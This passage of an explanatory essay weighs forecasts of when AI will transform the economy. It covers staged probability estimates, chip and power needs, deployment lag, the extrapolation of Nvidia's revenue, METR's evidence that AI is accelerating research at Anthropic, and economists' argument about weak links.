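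### Factories, wars and regulation

The fifth step requires enough chips and electricity to run AGI throughout the economy. Suppose AI has to replace a billion workers and each replacement needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Cotra's figure. That would take 10 billion H100s, which would draw 7 terawatts at 700 watts each, about twice the world's average electricity generation. The paper's own estimate of the brain's computation makes the requirement at least 10,000 times larger. But if each replacement needs only the 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of a current frontier model, 40 million H100s would be enough. They would draw 28 gigawatts, roughly the output of 28 large nuclear reactors.

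The cost of an hour of AI work and the number of factories the world has to build therefore both depend largely on the computation needed per worker. Someone who thinks the paper overestimates that computation should raise both the 16% for running costs and the 46% for chips and power.

The supply of chips has not held AI back much so far, since the compute in the largest training runs has grown faster than Cotra expected. But running AGI across the whole economy would need far more chips than training it.

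Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a world on track for AGI would build factories and power stations much faster than the world did in 2023. They applied this assumption less consistently to war. Their 30% chance that war would derail AGI depended heavily on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. A reader pointed out that if chip production had already expanded massively, as the fifth step requires, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on the current distribution of factories.

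The same reader applied this argument to regulation. Strict rules would also slow research and chip production, so if the first five steps are succeeding, strict rules are probably not in place. The estimate was based on the opposite assumption, that progress towards AGI would make regulation more likely. Both effects are plausible. A government might leave AI alone until it threatened most jobs and then intervene, and in that case the 30% chance of derailment is easy to defend.

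### Whether the probabilities should be multiplied

Several readers accused the paper of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities. The method can hide alternative routes to the same result. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have all succeeded, so they tend to underestimate the probabilities of the later ones.

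Jeff Kaufman, another participant in the debate, doubted that this is an established fallacy. Businesses use the same method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and it works better than a single overall guess. He wanted to see more examples before deciding whether the method usually misleads people. A business can measure what happens at each stage, though, and nobody has data on how often AGI projects succeed.

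Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps.

Christiano's main objection is that conditional probabilities do not solve the problem if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose success requires the sum of five independent quantities to be above its average, and each quantity is as likely to be above its own average as below. The chance of success is 50%. A forecaster who requires all five quantities to be above average gets 1 in 32, about 3%. Each conditional probability is correctly set at 50%, but the estimate is much too low because success doesn't require all five to be above average.

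Compute and algorithms can substitute for each other, since a better algorithm needs less compute and more compute can make up for a worse algorithm. Sanders answered that the paper forecasts chip production over a wide range of compute requirements and averages the results. This allows for some substitution, but the paper still treats the invention of algorithms and faster learning as separate requirements.

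The paper includes five types of events that could derail AGI but none that could speed it up. The reader who had questioned the Taiwan estimate showed how much this omission affects the result by adding three: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the final probability to about 14%. Giving each a 1% chance raises it to about 3%.

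Sanders accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer had not assigned these possibilities separate probabilities, and called doing so "very reasonable". The 14% is probably too high, since a world that has missed several steps may be decades behind, and a boom might not close the gap. But 0.4% is so small that even unlikely shortcuts can add more probability than that.

The physical steps are harder to dismiss. If the first three steps were certain, the product of the other seven would still be 10%. If the steps for robots, chips and power were also certain, it would be 38%. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work by 2043 therefore needs to explain how the world would build enough robots, chips and power supply in time, as well as why the software would be ready.

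Christiano argued that AI would automate research and development, and then help design the robots and chips. Sanders expected AI to speed up research more gradually. He argued that if AI did half the work of OpenAI's 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, but would still need time and chips for their experiments. Both thought this was probably their biggest disagreement.

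## Why capable AI might take decades to change the economy

A critic can accept all of Cotra's compute calculations and still expect transformative AI decades after the date they give, because AI cannot affect economic growth until many people use it.

### Barnett's three reasons

Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in a 2021 essay that forecasts like Cotra's left out three causes of delay. The first is deployment lag, the decades that most technologies take to go from a working version to wide use. The second is that people overestimate how general AI is, as researchers did in the 1950s and 1960s when they thought a program that mastered chess would soon master much else. The third is regulation, which he expected to slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. Barnett thought these effects would add a few decades even to optimistic forecasts, and he found it hard to see transformative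 AI arriving within 50 years.

The most important reply concerned deployment lag. Ordinary technologies spread slowly because people have to learn to use them and then decide to do so. One commenter argued that an AI able to do every part of a job better and more cheaply than a person would require no new skills from its users. It would enter the labour market like a highly educated immigrant, who finds work in weeks rather than decades. It could also start its own companies, without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

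Companies can adopt AI without reorganising work only if it can do whole jobs. If a system does 80% of a job, somebody has to reorganise the work around the other 20%. Today's models are partial systems like this, but companies can use them to prepare. A firm that has already connected its records and software to a weaker model can switch to a stronger one quickly, so some of the delay in adoption may pass before transformative AI exists.

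Other readers replied that Cotra's model estimates when transformative AI will be developed, not when it will be widely used, so leaving out deployment lag is not an error in the model. They are right, but anyone who reads her median as the year when economic growth reaches 30% still has to add time for deployment. One commenter who broadly agreed with Barnett about deployment and regulation added about five years. Barnett's estimate of a few decades is doubtful because it is based on the history of technologies that could not take over a person's job.

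One commenter argued that countries would have to permit AI or lose out to those that did. Barnett answered that regulators don't suffer the consequences of bad rules, citing nuclear power, which he said every country had made needlessly expensive. The commenter disputed the example on the grounds that even reactors that had paid off their construction costs produced electricity at about the same price as the cheapest solar and gas. A better objection to Barnett is that governments can restrict products much more easily than laboratory research. Regulation is therefore more likely to delay the economic effects of AI than its invention.

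Two years after the essay, Barnett said he no longer agreed with parts of his argument about generality. He had also shortened his forecast, mostly because he had thought more about other questions and recent progress had surprised him, though he still thought people underrated regulation. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an AI-generated account of a debate with his colleague Ege Erdil, he came to expect US growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35. Mowshowitz reports in *You Better Mechanize* that the two then co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, with the aim of automating the whole economy.

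### Erdil's extrapolation

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning any job a person can do from home. He put the chance of this within ten years at about 30%.

He thought revenue was the most reliable trend to extrapolate, because no benchmark measures how much of the economy AI can automate. He based his threshold on wages. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four to cover the world gives $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

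Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. If that figure doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in about 7.6 years. Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, but has doubled at most twice since, after adjusting for inflation. On his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

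Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a more recent figure for Nvidia's quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion in late 2026, or $463 billion annualized. The table shows how long revenue would take to reach $20 trillion from each starting point. The middle row assumes that the next doubling takes one year.

| Growth assumption | From 2024 | From late 2026 |
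|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year | 8 years | 5 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 34 years | 14 years |
| Revenue rises by a constant amount | 250 years | 83 years |

Under the first assumption, the date is still around 2032, because Nvidia has stayed on the trend. Under the second, it moves from the late 2050s to about 2041. Revenue has doubled a little more than twice since 2024, so on Erdil's slowing curve it should now be growing by about 40% a year, but it grew by 103%. This is clear evidence against the slowdown he expected, but it covers only two years, and the internet boom lasted ten.

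Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure because it reflects what companies spend on chips in the hope of earning money later. AI developers' revenue is closer to the value of the work AI does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*.

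Anthropic did not sustain that pace. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion for the quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but that its quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%. The slowdown fits Erdil's general expectation, but it does not yet support a date decades away, because a company growing 47% a quarter still multiplies its revenue almost fivefold in a year.

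The $20 trillion threshold is also questionable because it is based on AI earning as much as the workers it replaced. Todd notes that competition from freely available models tends to keep prices below the value of the work. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, only about two doublings above Nvidia's current revenue.

### Moravec's paradox

Erdil's second reason for choosing 20 years was Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy can be very hard for machines. Evolution improved movement, perception and everyday planning over hundreds of millions of years, but had almost no time to improve arithmetic or chess. Computers therefore have their largest advantage on tasks for which human brains are poorly suited. By Erdil's figures, they are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation,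 and less than ten times faster at multi-step research tasks.

In the podcast, he gave an example of what models lacked. A model had to find a password in one of 16 files, knowing that if a file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In another puzzle, the password was worth $3 and each search cost $1. With ten files, a sensible player would decline, but the models played and lost money. Barnett thought more training would fix these failures, as it had fixed earlier ones in games, language and mathematics, while Erdil suspected that solving each problem would reveal another.

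Erdil expected this advantage to shrink, so he assumed that AI would at first need about as much computation as the people it replaced. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the human population performs about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. All Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 could perform 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same as only four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper, spending $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times humanity's total in 20 years.

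The estimate depends on how much computation is needed to replace a worker, the same disputed quantity behind Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's cost of an hour's work. If a replacement needs only the 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of a current frontier model, the chips of 2024 could already have run 100 million of them. Erdil's better evidence was that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, close to world output per person, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much more capable.

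### Whether AI can speed up its own research

Revenue trends would be a poor guide if AI could suddenly accelerate its own development. In a software-only acceleration, AI improves the algorithms behind AI, and the improved systems do better research, without a matching growth in chips. Erdil doubted this would happen, for two main reasons. A researcher's job includes much more than writing code, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and many important ideas work only at large scale. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

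The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

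Researchers must have become far more productive for progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and since training compute had not sped up, algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. She then assumed that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and compute for experiments:

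Algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raised her estimate to about tenfold because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

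This formula already includes Erdil's bottleneck, since ten times the labour yields only about three times the progress. The tenfold progress in his scenario would take a hundred times the labour. The formula may still overstate progress, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce compute without limit. If researchers cannot test more ideas without more chips, progress will stop accelerating however many AI researchers there are.

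*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

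Still, METR's result counts against Erdil. He expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy, but at Anthropic the acceleration seems to have come before that. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. It also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

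### Weak links

Many economists would expect a long delay even if AI research kept accelerating. They reason that most work consists of tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks AI cannot do limit the value of those it can.

Suppose an insurance company spends ten hours of labour on each claim, nine on paperwork and one on inspecting the damage. If AI does the paperwork 100 times faster, each claim takes 1.09 hours, and the same staff can handle about nine times as many. If AI then becomes a million times faster, they can still handle only about ten times as many as they did without AI, because inspections already take up nearly all the remaining time.

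If AI does a share *s* of the work at no cost and people move to the rest, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds only about 3.5% a year. To grow 30% a year this way, the company would have to cut the human time needed for each claim by 23% every year.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that machines have not yet taken over. His example is software, which makes up about 2% of US output, so even an infinite supply would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026),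 he says that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a growth model on this idea and fitted it to US data. In their model, automation helps mainly because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year on a given task. Their forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. In one, output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by then, according to Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. That rate would be extraordinary, but it is less than half of Cotra's threshold.

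Coey's main criticism is that nothing in the model is specific to AI. New ideas improve every task in the same way, whereas real companies would direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population, and it relies on decades in which no machine could do a whole job. These criticisms are reasonable, because a weak link slows growth only while it lasts. But they do not show how quickly AI will remove the weak links that involve physical work, or those where customers or the law require a person.

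Other writers attribute the delay to institutions. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that health care, education and government make up a large part of the economy and change slowly however good the technology is. He expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make a country about 22% richer after 40 years than it would otherwise be.

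In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. People have taken up chatbots much faster, but asking a chatbot a question changes little about how a company operates.

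Electricity is a good comparison for AI systems that do part of a job, but a system that does the whole job is more like a skilled immigrant. Adoption could therefore be slow now and fast later. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that employers in areas such as medicine will want years of evidence that a system is reliable before they let it work alone. Barnett had made the same point about AI chief executives in the discussion of his essay.

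### The US economy in 2026

National statistics show no sign of transformative growth. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the late 1940s. At that rate, output could have grown by 30% only if Americans had worked 27% more hours. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports stalled hiring and an unemployment rate of 4.0%.

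These figures favour the case for slow change so far. Models that can do long software tasks and contribute to mathematics have had no obvious effect on economy-wide productivity, which is consistent with both weak links and deployment lag. The figures are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because someone who expects rapid growth after near-complete automation would also expect modest figures today. In the insurance example, output rises only 11% when AI takes over the first hour of each claim, but it doubles when AI takes over the ninth.

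US productivity growth looks better in the latest quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6% overall and only 0.3% in manufacturing. Software and office work might be improving first, which would fit Moravec's paradox. But quarterly productivity figures are erratic, so one quarter settles little, and the official release did not explain why manufacturing grew more slowly.

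AI's effect on the job market is equally unclear. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study suggests AI as a possible cause. But the decline began when models could do only very short tasks, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. The gap also comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, which makes it hard to separate AI's effect from that of higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.
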